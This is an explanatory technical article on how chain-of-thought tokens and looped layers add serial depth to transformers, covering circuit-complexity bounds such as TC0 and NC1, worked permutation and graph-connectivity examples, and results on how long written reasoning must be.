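# Chain of thought and looped layers as substitutes for depth in transformers

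## Layers, serial steps and the ways to get more of them

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly every current large language model. Given a piece of text, it computes the probability of each word or word fragment that could come next. To generate text, software picks one fragment, appends it and runs the network again. Each run puts the text through the same number of processing stages, however hard the next fragment is to work out. Some problems need many steps in sequence, and these can exceed what a fixed number of stages can carry out. One remedy is chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate text and reads it back before answering. Another is to loop the network, applying the same stages several times within a single run.

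### One forward pass

The word fragments are called tokens. A token may be a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of, for example, 128,000 tokens. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard transformer computation in a form close to that of the GPT models.

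The network first looks up each token in a learned table to get a vector, a list of numbers that in large models is thousands of entries long. It then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The resulting vectors go through a stack of L layers, each with two parts.

Attention moves information between positions. At every position i, the layer multiplies the vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It scores each position j, up to and including i, by the dot product of i's query with j's key. The softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the layer uses these weights to average the values. A fourth matrix transforms the average, and the layer adds the result to the vector at i.

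The feed-forward network then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant vector, sets negative entries to zero, applies a second matrix and constant, and adds the result to the original vector. Real models also rescale the vectors along the way, but Li and colleagues leave this out for simplicity. After the last layer, an output matrix and another softmax convert the vector at the final position into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. One run through all the layers and this output step is called a forward pass.

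Information can travel in only two directions. It moves up because the vectors at each layer depend on those at the layer below, and it moves forward along the text because the scores at position i cover only positions up to i. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, draw the layers stacked vertically with the text running left to right, so a path inside the network can go up or right, but not down. If a 32-layer model computes a result at layer 20 while processing the 50th token, layers 21 to 32 can use it at the 50th position and all later ones, but layer 5 at the 51st position can't.

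Because of this restriction, no layer has to wait for a higher layer at an earlier position. The whole text is available during training, so the hardware can process all positions in a layer at once. During generation, the software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache, so a new pass has to compute vectors only for the newest position. The cache doesn't give lower layers access to the results of higher ones, because each layer reads only the keys and values that the same layer produced earlier.

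Serial depth is the number of computing steps that must happen one after another. A forward pass through a model with L layers has a serial depth of L layers, regardless of the length of the text. A 32-layer model processing a 10,000-token prompt performs 320,000 layer computations, one per token per layer, but the longest chain of dependent ones is 32. Layers are a coarse unit because each layer contains serial steps of its own. For example, the average inside attention adds up as many terms as there are positions, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues count as a tree of pairwise additions, 14 levels deep for 10,000 tokens. Layers are still precise enough for comparing the ways to get more depth.

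### What a written token adds

Each token the software picks becomes input to the bottom layer in the next forward pass. In a standard transformer, this is the only way information from higher layers can return to lower ones. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe the written text as a form of working memory and point out that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to pass through it.

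A model that writes T tokens and then a one-token answer makes T + 1 forward passes. Each pass can depend on the token the previous pass produced, so the longest chain has (T + 1) × L layer steps, or about T × L. With 32 layers and 1,000 written tokens, that is 32,032 steps in a row, against 32 for an immediate answer. This is the most serial work the model can do, and a model that spends its thousand tokens restating the question does little of it. The theorems on written steps concern what a model could do with these steps if it had the right parameters.

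The channel is also narrow. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 conveys at most log₂ 128,000, or about 17, bits, and a token that was easy to predict conveys much less. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. The 17-bit limit applies only to information that has to get from a high layer back to a low one. Attention at layer 21 of the new position can still read what earlier positions held at that layer, at full width.

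### Looping, and why filler is different

Weight tying means using the same parameters in more than one layer application. A looped transformer does this to gain depth. Before predicting a token, it runs a stack of k layers r times, using the output vectors of each run as the input to the next, which gives an effective depth of k × r. For example, four layers run eight times have an effective depth of 32 with the parameters of four layers. This saves parameters but not computation, since a repeated layer takes as much computation as a new one of the same size. The universal transformer of 2018 loops a single layer (k = 1).

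In a loop, the entire vector at every position returns to the first layer of the stack, which removes both the 17-bit limit and the readable record. Unrolling the loop gives an ordinary stack of k × r layers, some of them identical, in which information still moves only up and right. If r never changes, a looped model is a fixed-depth model with fewer parameters. But r can also increase for longer or harder inputs without adding any parameters.

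Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss hybrid proposals that feed the final vector back as the next position's input in place of a token. Computation still returns to the bottom layer, but the information passed back is no longer limited to a single token.

Filler tokens lengthen the text, as written reasoning does, but they add only width, meaning room for parallel work, and no depth. If 100 dots follow a question, a 32-layer model gets 100 more positions and so 3,200 more layer applications. But the dots are all fixed in advance, so the last layer's output at one dot can't affect the first layer's input at the next, and the longest chain of serial layer applications is still 32. The same is true when the model generates the dots itself, if each dot is certain to come, because a certain token carries no information.

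### Sixteen permutations

A small problem shows the differences in numbers. A permutation of five objects in a row, ABCDE, is an instruction for rearranging them, such as "swap the first two" or "move the last to the front". The swap gives BACDE, and the move then gives EBACD. In the opposite order, the results are EABCD and then AEBCD. Because order matters, counting how often each instruction occurs isn't enough to find the final arrangement. Grouping doesn't matter, so one can combine the second and third instructions and then put the first in front of the result. There are 120 permutations of five objects, so combining any two is a lookup in a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries.

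A list of 16 permutations can be composed into a single permutation with the same effect. Working from left to right takes 15 compositions, each of which depends on the result of the one before. Composing neighbouring pairs in a tree instead turns 16 permutations into 8, then 4, then 2, then 1. This also takes 15 compositions, but only 4 rounds.

Suppose, as a simplification, that one layer can do one round, with attention fetching the other permutation and the feed-forward network looking up the product. A fixed stack can then run the tree in four layers. In the first layer, position 2 combines permutations 1 and 2, position 4 combines 3 and 4, and so on along the list. The second layer reaches back two positions, the third four and the fourth eight, and position 16 then holds the answer. Each position fetches only from earlier ones, as attention requires.

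With three layers, this method can compose at most eight permutations. A bigger lookup table can make up for the missing depth. If each layer could compose four permutations at once, two layers would be enough for 16, but the table would need 120⁴ entries, about 207 million. With the tree method, a 32-layer model could in principle compose 2³² permutations, over four billion, which is far more than fits in any prompt. Training might not produce the tree method, though. A 32-layer model that had learned to work from left to right, one composition per layer, would fail at the 34th permutation.

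Writing out a running product requires far fewer layers. The model writes the product of the first two permutations as a token, then combines that token with the third permutation, and continues until the 15th written token is the answer. Each pass needs enough layers to find the next permutation and do one lookup, and that number doesn't have to grow with the list. One token can hold each product, since the 120 permutations of five objects take under 7 bits. The 40,320 permutations of eight objects also fit in a vocabulary of 128,000, but the 362,880 permutations of nine objects don't, so each running product then needs two tokens.

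Chain of thought wastes depth here, because a 32-layer model goes through 480 layer steps to make 15 compositions. The model could mix the methods instead. With two rounds of composition per pass, each new token can combine the running result with three more permutations, so five tokens cover the list.

A loop can run the tree with a single layer repeated four times. Each round performs the same operation with double the reach, so the vectors have to encode which round it is. A longer list needs more repetitions of the same layer. Adding dots after the list as filler tokens would not help the three-layer stack, because it would still have only three rounds.

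| Method | 16 permutations | 1,024 permutations |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed stack, as a tree | 4 layers | 10 layers |
| Written running product | 15 tokens | 1,023 tokens |
| One looped layer, as a tree | 4 repeats | 10 repeats |

The tree works because composition gives the same result however the steps are grouped. Many computations can't be regrouped this way, or no one has found a way to do it, and a transformer with a modest number of layers or loops has no obvious shortcut for them.

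### Six complexity classes

Complexity theory provides terms for describing which problems have shortcuts. It classifies problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the input length n. Several of its classes are defined using Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, without feedback. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each input length has its own circuit. "Polynomial" below means at most some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

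| Class | What it allows | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of polynomial size and constant depth, with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs, plus NOT | Adding two binary integers |
| TC0 | The same, plus MAJORITY gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 | Multiplying two binary integers |
| NC1 | Circuits of polynomial size whose gates take at most two inputs and whose depth grows like log n | Composing n permutations of five objects |
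| L | A program whose working memory grows like log n, apart from the input, which it can read but not change | Deciding whether a path joins two points in a network of two-way links |
| NL | The same memory, but the program may guess, and a "yes" counts if some series of guesses leads to it | The same question with one-way links |
| P | A program whose number of steps is polynomial | Computing the output of a given circuit on a given input |

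AC0 and TC0 matter for transformers because their circuits have constant depth, like a stack of layers that stays the same as the input grows. NC1 corresponds to the tree, which combines items in pairs and needs one more round each time the list doubles. Logarithmic memory has room for only about a fixed number of pointers into the input. A circuit with enough room to work in parallel can also solve the path-finding problem in NL by doubling, finding all connections of up to two links, then four, then eight. Nobody knows a fundamentally faster way to evaluate an arbitrary circuit than following its gates in order, level by level.

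Each class in the table contains the ones above it. For the circuit classes, this assumes that a simple program can generate the circuit for each n. Without that condition, even AC0 contains problems that no computer can solve. Allowing depth (log n)ᵏ instead of constant or logarithmic depth gives the larger classes ACᵏ, TCᵏ and NCᵏ. Their union, NC, holds the problems that polynomially many processors can solve in polylogarithmic time, and it contains NL.

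TC0 is strictly larger than AC0, because TC0 circuits can compute both majority and parity (whether the number of 1s in the input is odd), and AC0 circuits can compute neither. Most researchers believe that each class in the sequence TC0, NC1, L, NL, P is strictly larger than the one before it, but no one has proved this for any of them, or even ruled out that TC0 equals P.

Such proofs are hard because they have to rule out every possible circuit or program. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow uses neural networks as an example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). A proof that P differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, would have to show, among other things, that every possible setting of a network's weights fails on some problem in NP.

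AI systems proved many results in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but the best-known ones don't narrow these gaps. An OpenAI manuscript, which Fortnow lists in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), shows that random choices add no power to L, but this doesn't address whether the guesses allowed in NL do. In November Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow called it the most important complexity result of the year so far, but wrote that it gives no technique for separating the traditional classes.

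Another OpenAI proof illustrates how far known circuit lower bounds are from separating TC0 from NC1. According to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), it shows that checking whether all items in a list are different requires Boolean circuits that grow faster than the list. All earlier bounds of this kind were linear. Separating the two classes would require proving that no polynomial number of gates is enough for some problem in NC1, although only for circuits of constant depth.

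The permutation problem is outside AC0 because a circuit that composes permutations can also compute parity, which AC0 circuits cannot. If each 1 in a string of bits is encoded as "swap the first two objects" and each 0 as "change nothing", the combined permutation is a swap exactly when the number of 1s is odd. That the problem with five objects is also outside TC0 is a conjecture, though Li and colleagues describe it as widely held. TC0 circuits can solve the problem for four or fewer objects. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that with five it is as hard as anything in NC1, so if TC0 circuits could solve it, they could solve every problem in NC1.

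## What fixed depth cannot compute and what written steps add

A transformer with a fixed number of layers is much like a constant-depth circuit, and several theorems make the comparison exact. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that TC0 circuits can reproduce any single forward pass of such a transformer, given some assumptions about its arithmetic. So no choice of parameters, and therefore no training method, lets it solve a problem outside TC0 in one pass.

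### The TC0 bound and its assumptions

The theorem concerns transformers whose number of layers stays fixed as the input length n grows. Each number inside the network may have O(log n) bits, and the vectors may get longer with n as long as the parameter count stays below some polynomial in n.

For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20. Twenty bits can hold the number of a position, or the weight 1/n that attention gives each position when it averages them all equally, but not the whole text. Other researchers had already shown that transformers with infinitely precise numbers are Turing-complete, meaning they can run any algorithm. Merrill and Sabharwal considered logarithmic precision more realistic, because real models use 16 or 32 bits per number, which is small compared with the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could read.

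The proof goes through a layer operation by operation. Attention and feed-forward networks multiply numbers, add up as many as n of them, divide, compare and take exponentials, and constant-depth circuits with MAJORITY gates can do all of this. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how to combine these small circuits, first within a layer and then across layers. With a constant number of layers, the total depth stays constant. The averaging inside attention requires MAJORITY gates, so the circuits are in TC0 instead of AC0.

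Earlier bounds allowed an unrelated circuit for each input length. In Merrill and Sabharwal's bound, a single program with logarithmic memory can generate the circuits for every length, so the problems that one-pass transformers can solve also fall within the complexity classes L and P.

More precise arithmetic doesn't help much, so the limit comes mainly from the depth. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, proved the same bound for numbers with polynomially many bits, such as n². For a simplified transformer, in which attention averages equally over the highest-scoring positions and nothing rescales the vectors, the bound holds without any rounding.

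### Rounding and the AC0 bound

These proofs assume that each sum is computed exactly and rounded once at the end. Li and colleagues objected that real hardware rounds after every addition, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions. With two significant digits, 100 + 3 rounds back to 100, so adding 3 twice changes nothing, but adding the 3s together first and then adding 6 to 100 gives 110. They proved that the TC0 bound still holds under this kind of rounding for fixed-point numbers of logarithmic precision. They left the question open for floating-point numbers, which use some of their bits for an exponent.

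If the number of bits is constant, the same paper proves a stricter limit: one forward pass can compute only functions in AC0. A rounded running total can take only as many values as the number format has, and adding the same number to two totals never reverses their order. Adding the same number repeatedly therefore can't make the total cycle, as a counter for odd and even would have to, so AC0 circuits can simulate it. In the two-digit example, adding ones brings the total up to 100, where it stays.

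Every number format used in practice has a fixed number of bits, so AC0 is formally the right class for a real model. But in the standard 32-bit format, a running total of ones doesn't stop growing until 2²⁴, about 16.8 million, which is well beyond a prompt of a million tokens. Logarithmic precision therefore describes prompts of that size better.

Li and colleagues showed that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially long vectors can solve every problem in AC0 with constant precision and every problem in TC0 with logarithmic precision, so both upper bounds are tight.

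### Problems out of reach in one pass

Barrington's theorem implies that no fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision can compose sequences of permutations of five objects at every length, unless TC0 equals NC1. At constant precision, this limit holds without assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ, because the problem includes parity, which is outside AC0.

The same reasoning applies to true-or-false formulas such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1). Chiang notes that transformers can check in one pass whether the brackets match, but deciding whether the formula is true is as hard as anything in NC1, so they cannot do it in one pass if TC0 differs from NC1. For problems as hard as anything in P, such as solving a system of linear equations, the weaker assumption that TC0 differs from P is enough to rule out a one-pass solution.

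*Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) studies questions with a tree structure, in which each answer depends on the answers to smaller questions. An example is which US state's highest mountain has the lowest elevation. A transformer with enough layers can work up the tree one level per layer. But if TC0 differs from NC1, then for every depth L and every polynomial P there is some question size n at which no transformer with L layers, fewer than P(n) parameters and logarithmic precision can answer all the questions. This n depends on L and P, and the theorem gives no way to calculate it.

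A model that cannot answer every question of size n might still get only a few rare ones wrong. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) rules this out for some problems. It defines a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy that constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can reach on random inputs. For composing long random sequences of the 60 even permutations of five objects (those that take an even number of swaps), the ceiling is barely above 1 in 60, the accuracy of random guessing. This result assumes that TC0 differs from NC1, since otherwise such circuits could compose the permutations perfectly. The ceiling also applies to any constant number of forward passes, so a chain of thought with a fixed maximum length cannot exceed it.

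### One token per gate

Li and colleagues proved that if circuits with T(n) gates solve a problem, for any polynomial T of the input length n, then a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it with a chain of thought of about T(n) tokens. Constant precision and vectors whose length grows only like log n are enough. The result holds for circuits of any depth, even when each gate depends on the output of the one before it.

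In the proof, each written token is the value of one gate. For example, a circuit of five gates can take three input bits and output 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1 and the third is also 1. The input tokens occupy positions 1 to 3, and the gate values occupy positions 4 to 8. The vector that encodes each position also specifies the next gate's type and the positions of its inputs. For the input 1, 0, 1, the computation runs as follows.

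| Latest position | Instruction stored there | Values fetched | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | OR of positions 1 and 2 | 1 and 0 | 1, at position 4 |
| 4 | AND of positions 1 and 2 | 1 and 0 | 0, at position 5 |
| 5 | NOT of position 5 | 0 | 1, at position 6 |
| 6 | AND of positions 4 and 6 | 1 and 1 | 1, at position 7 |
| 7 | AND of positions 7 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 1, at position 8 |

Each row is one forward pass. Attention fetches the two values by matching addresses. Suppose each position's key is its own number in binary, with −1 in place of 0. A query containing the address of position 4 then has a larger dot product with position 4's key than with any other, so scaling up the scores gives that position nearly all the weight. With a constant number of bits, this needs a more careful encoding, because long sums can stall as the total of ones did. The feed-forward network then applies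 OR, AND or NOT to the fetched values, using a table of a few entries.

The last gate in this circuit is four levels deep, counting from the inputs. Unlike a row of dots, the written steps contain the gates' values. The transformer feeds these values back into its first layer, so each gate's inputs are already computed when they are needed. It would therefore need no more layers for a circuit with a thousand levels than it does here.

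The position vectors encode the circuit's wiring, so the transformer doesn't have to compute it. The theorem allows different parameters for every input length, so with polynomially many written steps the transformer's power equals P/poly, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve when each input length may have its own unrelated circuit. P/poly contains P and also some problems that no single program can solve, so the theorem is too generous to describe one model that handles inputs of every length.

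*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) constructs a transformer with a single set of parameters that simulates a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, which moves heads along tapes and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each written token records the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the directions its heads moved in one step. Because no token holds the whole tape, the transformer finds the symbol under a head by adding up the head's earlier moves to get its position, locating the most recent step at which the head was there, and reading what the machine wrote at that step.

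Attention complicates this because it computes averages, not sums. A head at square 3 is represented as 3/10 at the tenth token and 3/20 at the twentieth, and the two values must be recognised as the same position. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, a rescaling step that real transformers already use. They apply it to the vector (x, y, −x, −y), where x is the average and y is 1/10 at the tenth token and 1/20 at the twentieth. The result has length 1 and depends only on the ratio of x to y, which is 3 in both cases. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 exactly when their ratios are equal.

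This construction assumes that attention averages equally over the top-scoring positions, that tokens attend to earlier positions but not to themselves, and that layer normalisation takes a slightly generalised form. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can also simulate any Turing machine if the chain's length is unlimited.

He and colleagues started instead from a model that already succeeds at the task. If its accuracy is above the task's ceiling for constant-depth computation, no such computation could have written its chains, even approximately, because the model needs only one forward pass to get the answer from a completed chain. Replacing the chain with text that ignores its content, such as a restatement of the question, brings the accuracy back down to the ceiling or below. These results apply to any transformer with logarithmic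 precision, however it was trained, and they don't require the chain to be readable or an accurate account of the model's reasoning.

### From logarithmic to polynomial chains

How much a chain of thought adds depends on how its length grows with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much it adds at different rates of growth, and later authors have tightened one of those results.

| Written tokens for an input of length n | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
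|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Only problems in L, later tightened to TC0 |
| About n | All regular languages and anything a Turing machine does in about n steps, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

The bound of L for logarithmic chains holds because a program can simulate the transformer in little memory, running one pass at a time, storing only the tokens written so far and reusing its workspace. Kolaitis and Sengupta give TC0 as the current bound. Li and colleagues explain that the extra steps add so little because there are only polynomially many possible chains of that length. A circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the transformer would have written. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about n¹⁷ possible chains of log₂ n tokens, or 10⁵¹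 for an input of 1,000 tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal hadn't found a concrete reasoning problem for which logarithmically many steps would help.

Chains of thought whose length grows linearly with the input are the shortest that clearly add power, if TC0 differs from NC1. They let a transformer recognise any regular language, which is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading from left to right. The transformer writes the machine's state after each input token, just as it can write the running product of a list of permutations.

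Simulating the transformer on an ordinary computer shows that linear chains can solve only problems solvable in roughly n² time, and polynomial chains only problems in P. With n input tokens and t written ones, the transformer makes n + t passes, each comparing the newest position with at most n + t others. The total work grows like n² + t², apart from logarithmic factors, so a polynomial chain takes polynomial time. Conversely, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction turns a Turing machine's polynomially many steps into polynomially many tokens, so polynomial chains solve exactly the problems in P. With the same construction, about n² tokens are enough to decide whether one-way links connect two points in a network.

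*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, November 2026) shows that lengthening the chain from r to r^(1+ε) tokens, for any positive ε, strictly enlarges the set of problems that fixed-depth transformers can solve. This holds for chains at least as long as the input. For inputs of length n, for example, these transformers can solve some problems with n^1.01 tokens that they can't solve with n. Unlike the permutation result, this doesn't depend on a conjecture.

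The proof starts from a classical theorem that Turing machines with sufficiently more time can solve strictly more problems. Because t written tokens can simulate t machine steps, and about t³ machine steps can simulate t written tokens, chains of length t⁹ must solve some problems that chains of length t cannot. To narrow this gap, the proof assumes that n and n^1.01 tokens have equal power on inputs of length n, and derives a contradiction. Appending blank symbols to an input makes it longer without making the problem harder, so a chain of the same length is shorter relative to the input. This extends the assumed equality to n^1.02, then n^1.03, and eventually past n⁹, which contradicts the earlier result. The argument doesn't produce a natural problem that needs the extra tokens.

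Guhao Feng and colleagues had already proved in 2023 that a fixed-depth transformer can evaluate arithmetic expressions with a chain of thought but, if TC0 differs from NC1, not without one. Their chain rewrites the whole expression after each operation, so (6 + 2) × (4 − 5) becomes 8 × (4 − 5), then 8 × (−1), then −8. Yehudai and colleagues point out that for an expression of n symbols this takes n + (n − 1) + (n − 2) + … tokens, or about 5,000 for 100 symbols. Their own two-layer construction writes only the partial answers, here 8, −1 and −8, and needs no more than n tokens. Its input is easier, though, because the position vectors already contain the tree structure, which Feng's transformer has to work out from the brackets. Feng and colleagues also studied dynamic programming, which fills in a table of partial results, each computed from earlier ones. A chain of thought suits this method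 well because the written tokens can serve as the table.

### How many steps particular problems need

A construction that uses n chain-of-thought tokens doesn't show that n tokens are necessary. Tight lower bounds exist only for simplified transformers, and they depend heavily on how the transformer is simplified.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that when each attention head reads only the highest-scoring position, the chain must grow at least linearly with the input for parity, the middle digit of a product of two binary numbers and the median of a list. Deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph needs a number of tokens proportional to the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points. None of the four bounds depends on an unproven conjecture, and explicit constructions match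 them up to logarithmic factors. For multiplication, the construction uses a Fourier transform and about N log N tokens for N-digit numbers, where the school method would take N².

The proof fixes a fraction of the input bits to draw the attention heads to them, so that every vector in the network depends on only a few of the bits left free. Fixing a few more bits for each written token then determines the entire chain and the answer. If the chain grew more slowly than the input, many bits would still be free once the answer was determined. This is impossible for parity, because flipping any one free bit changes the answer. In small trained transformers, Amiri and colleagues could drop about two in three of the running parities from the chain, which shortens it but leaves its length linear in the input.

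*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the flow of information. At any point in the text, only a fixed number of summary bits and a fixed number of individual tokens from before that point can influence what the model computes after it. The computation before and after that point is otherwise unrestricted. Under these limits, the number of written tokens a model needs grows linearly with the length of the input when it must decide whether a string has more ones than zeros, whether two earlier numbers and the last one add up to a multiple of a given number, or whether a path connects two points. The proof uses two beginnings that require different answers but give the same summary and the same visible tokens, and shows that they remain indistinguishable through every written step. Some hard problems need shorter chains. Following a series of pointers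 takes a number of tokens that depends on how many pointers there are to follow, not on the length of the rest of the input. In the paper's experiments, the length of GPT-5.2's reasoning on the three linear problems grew roughly in proportion to the length of the input.

The two models give different bounds even for the simplest problems. Parity needs a linear chain with hard attention but no chain with limited information flow, because one summary bit can record whether the count of ones so far is odd. Majority needs a linear chain with limited information flow, yet one head of ordinary softmax attention with logarithmic precision can solve it in a single pass by averaging the bits. So neither set of bounds carries over directly to a real model, which can average, but only imprecisely. For transformers with logarithmic precision, the number of tokens needed for the tree-shaped questions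 of Yehudai and colleagues is still unknown. It is at most n and, if TC0 differs from NC1, more than logarithmic.

A cruder argument covers transformers in general. Tomlinson and colleagues note that if every algorithm for a problem takes at least t(n) time, a transformer needs at least about t(n)/n² tokens to solve it, because otherwise simulating the transformer would be a faster algorithm. The hardest problems in NP therefore cannot be solved with chains of polynomial length unless P equals NP. For most problems in P, the argument gives no useful bound, because nobody has proved that they take much more than linear time.

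### What the theorems imply for a particular model

None of these bounds limits a 100-layer model reading a 10,000-token prompt. Merrill and Sabharwal warned in their first paper that the limits apply only to large enough inputs and leave open what transformers can do on small ones. In He and colleagues' result, the input length at which accuracy must fall to the ceiling also depends on the circuit's depth and size. At any single input length, a big enough table could store every answer, and "polynomially many parameters" is meaningful only when the length varies.

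The theorem applies to models whose depth stays fixed as the input grows. But the depth needed to compose permutations grows so slowly that a real model may never run out of layers. With the tree method, even 32 layers could compose more permutations than fit in any prompt. Looped transformers exploit this slow growth.

Fixed depth is a more plausible obstacle where no shortcut like the tree is known. Consider a circuit of two-input gates with 1,000 levels. A layer could compute three levels at once by using a table of 256 entries to look up the result for the eight bits that feed into them. A 100-layer model would have to compute ten levels per layer, which involves up to 1,024 bits and a table of 2¹⁰²⁴ entries. This rules out a lookup table for ten levels, but a cleverer method might exist, and excluding it would take circuit lower bounds far beyond any that mathematicians have proved.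 Some results separate one depth from the next without relying on a conjecture. Yehudai and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Chen, Peng and Wu that transformers with L layers are strictly weaker than those with L + 1 at applying a series of functions one after another, though this result is also asymptotic.

The positive theorems have the same weakness, since a chain of n⁵ tokens is polynomial but requires 10¹⁵ forward passes for an input of 1,000 tokens. They also show only that suitable parameters exist. Merrill and Sabharwal stress in their 2023 paper that the upper bounds restrict every trained model, whereas the constructions don't imply that training will find anything like them.

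Parity lies within TC0, and researchers have built transformers that compute it in one pass, but training rarely finds such a solution for long strings. Amiri and colleagues attribute this to parity's sensitivity. Every bit affects the answer, so even a small change to the parameters ruins the result. When the model writes out the running parity, each step depends on only two bits, and training succeeds. Written steps can therefore help with a problem that doesn't need the extra depth, so a model's improvement with a chain of thought isn't by itself evidence that the task was too serial for one pass.

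Theorists have begun to study which solutions training finds. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) considers a task of following links along a chain, which fixed-depth transformers can't do in one step if TC0 differs from NC1. A single-layer transformer can do it by writing out the links one at a time, but several other procedures, some of them long and wasteful, also earn a high reward. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer leads to step-by-step reasoning on this task, given the right training data.

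## What looping adds, and how it compares with written steps

The TC0 bound assumes that the number of layers stays the same as the input grows, so it doesn't apply to a looped transformer that runs its layers more times on longer inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that, for inputs of length n, about log n loops are enough to recognise any regular language and to decide whether a path connects two points in a graph. If TC0 differs from NC1, no fixed-depth transformer can solve either problem in one pass at every input length.

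### Regular languages in log n loops

The model runs its opening layers once, repeats a middle block, and then runs its closing layers once. The parameters are the same for every input length n, but the middle block repeats log₂ n times, rounded up.

For regular languages, the loop uses the same tree method as for permutations. Each input symbol corresponds to a small table that gives the next state for every state the machine could be in. Two neighbouring tables combine into one, and the grouping doesn't matter, so log₂ n rounds of combining pairs give a table for the whole string. The construction has no opening layers, eight repeated layers and nine closing layers, so a string of 1,024 symbols needs 8 × 10 + 9 = 89 layer applications.

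Eight layers per round is a lot for one table lookup, and much of the computation is bookkeeping. Because every round uses the same parameters, the block must compute whether each position takes part in the current round, which involves dividing position numbers and finding remainders. Layers can also only add to the vectors, so the block has to cancel its own intermediate values before the next round begins. If each round can have its own layers, four per round are enough, plus five at the end.

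Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, need only one layer per round to compose permutations, because their position vectors depend on the length of the list. With 16 permutations, position i combines the entries at positions 2i − 17 and 2i − 16 in every round. Position 16 combines 15 and 16, position 15 combines 13 and 14, and so on down to position 9, which combines 1 and 2. The eight products then fill positions 9 to 16 in the right order, so the same layer can halve the list again without any information about which round it is. For permutations of five objects, the layer has two attention heads, vectors of 36 numbers and 14,442 hidden units, of which 14,400 store the table of products.

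An unrolled loop is an ordinary stack, so these results also show what a fixed number of layers can do on inputs of limited length. With four layers per round plus five more, 32 layers are enough to recognize any regular language on strings of up to 64 symbols, and 80 layers are enough for strings of up to 262,144. (Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000 because they don't round log₂ n up to a whole number.) A better construction might handle longer strings with the same number of layers.

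Making the model wider is far less efficient than looping its layers. A fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 as long as its width is polynomial in n, so its width would have to grow faster than any polynomial to recognise all regular languages. The number of written tokens would have to grow faster than log n, because logarithmic chains also stay within TC0. Both bounds assume that TC0 differs from NC1. The bound on written tokens is weak because it doesn't rule out (log n)² tokens, whereas the known construction uses about n.

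The contrast between depth and width also appears in training. Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary, unlooped transformers to compose even permutations of five objects and recorded the longest list on which accuracy stayed at 95% or more. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers. In six-layer models, doubling the width added only about seven permutations. According to their fitted lines, a 24-layer model of width 512 can compose a list of about 310 permutations, and a six-layer model of width 1,024 can compose about 30.

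### Connectivity by doubling

In one example, 65 points are numbered 0 to 64, with a one-way link from each point to the next, and the task is to decide whether a path leads from point 0 to point 64. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer keeps a table with a true-or-false entry for every ordered pair of points. At the start, the entry for (i, j) is true if i links to j or if i and j are the same point. In each loop, the entry becomes true if, for some point k, the entries for (i, k) and (k, j) are both true.

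| Loops completed | Longest path covered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 link |
| 1 | 2 links |
| 2 | 4 links |
| 3 | 8 links |
| 4 | 16 links |
| 5 | 32 links |
| 6 | 64 links |

After six loops, the entry for (0, 64) is true. The loops also find shorter paths, such as those with 37 links, because every point counts as connected to itself, so either half of a path can be shorter than the maximum.

Each loop takes two layers. The input has one token per pair of points, followed by one filler token for every triple (i, k, j). In the first layer, each triple's filler token checks whether the entries for (i, k) and (k, j) are both true. In the second, the token for (i, j) attends to all the triples that start at i and end at j, and its entry becomes true if any of them passed the check. Before the loops, 17 opening layers identify the pair or triple at each position and fill in the first table. One closing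 layer reads off the answer. With six loops, the computation takes 17 + 12 + 1 = 30 layer applications.

It also takes 65³ = 274,625 filler tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal note that 80 layers are enough for graphs of 2.1 billion points, but such a graph would need about 10²⁸ filler tokens, so width is the obstacle.

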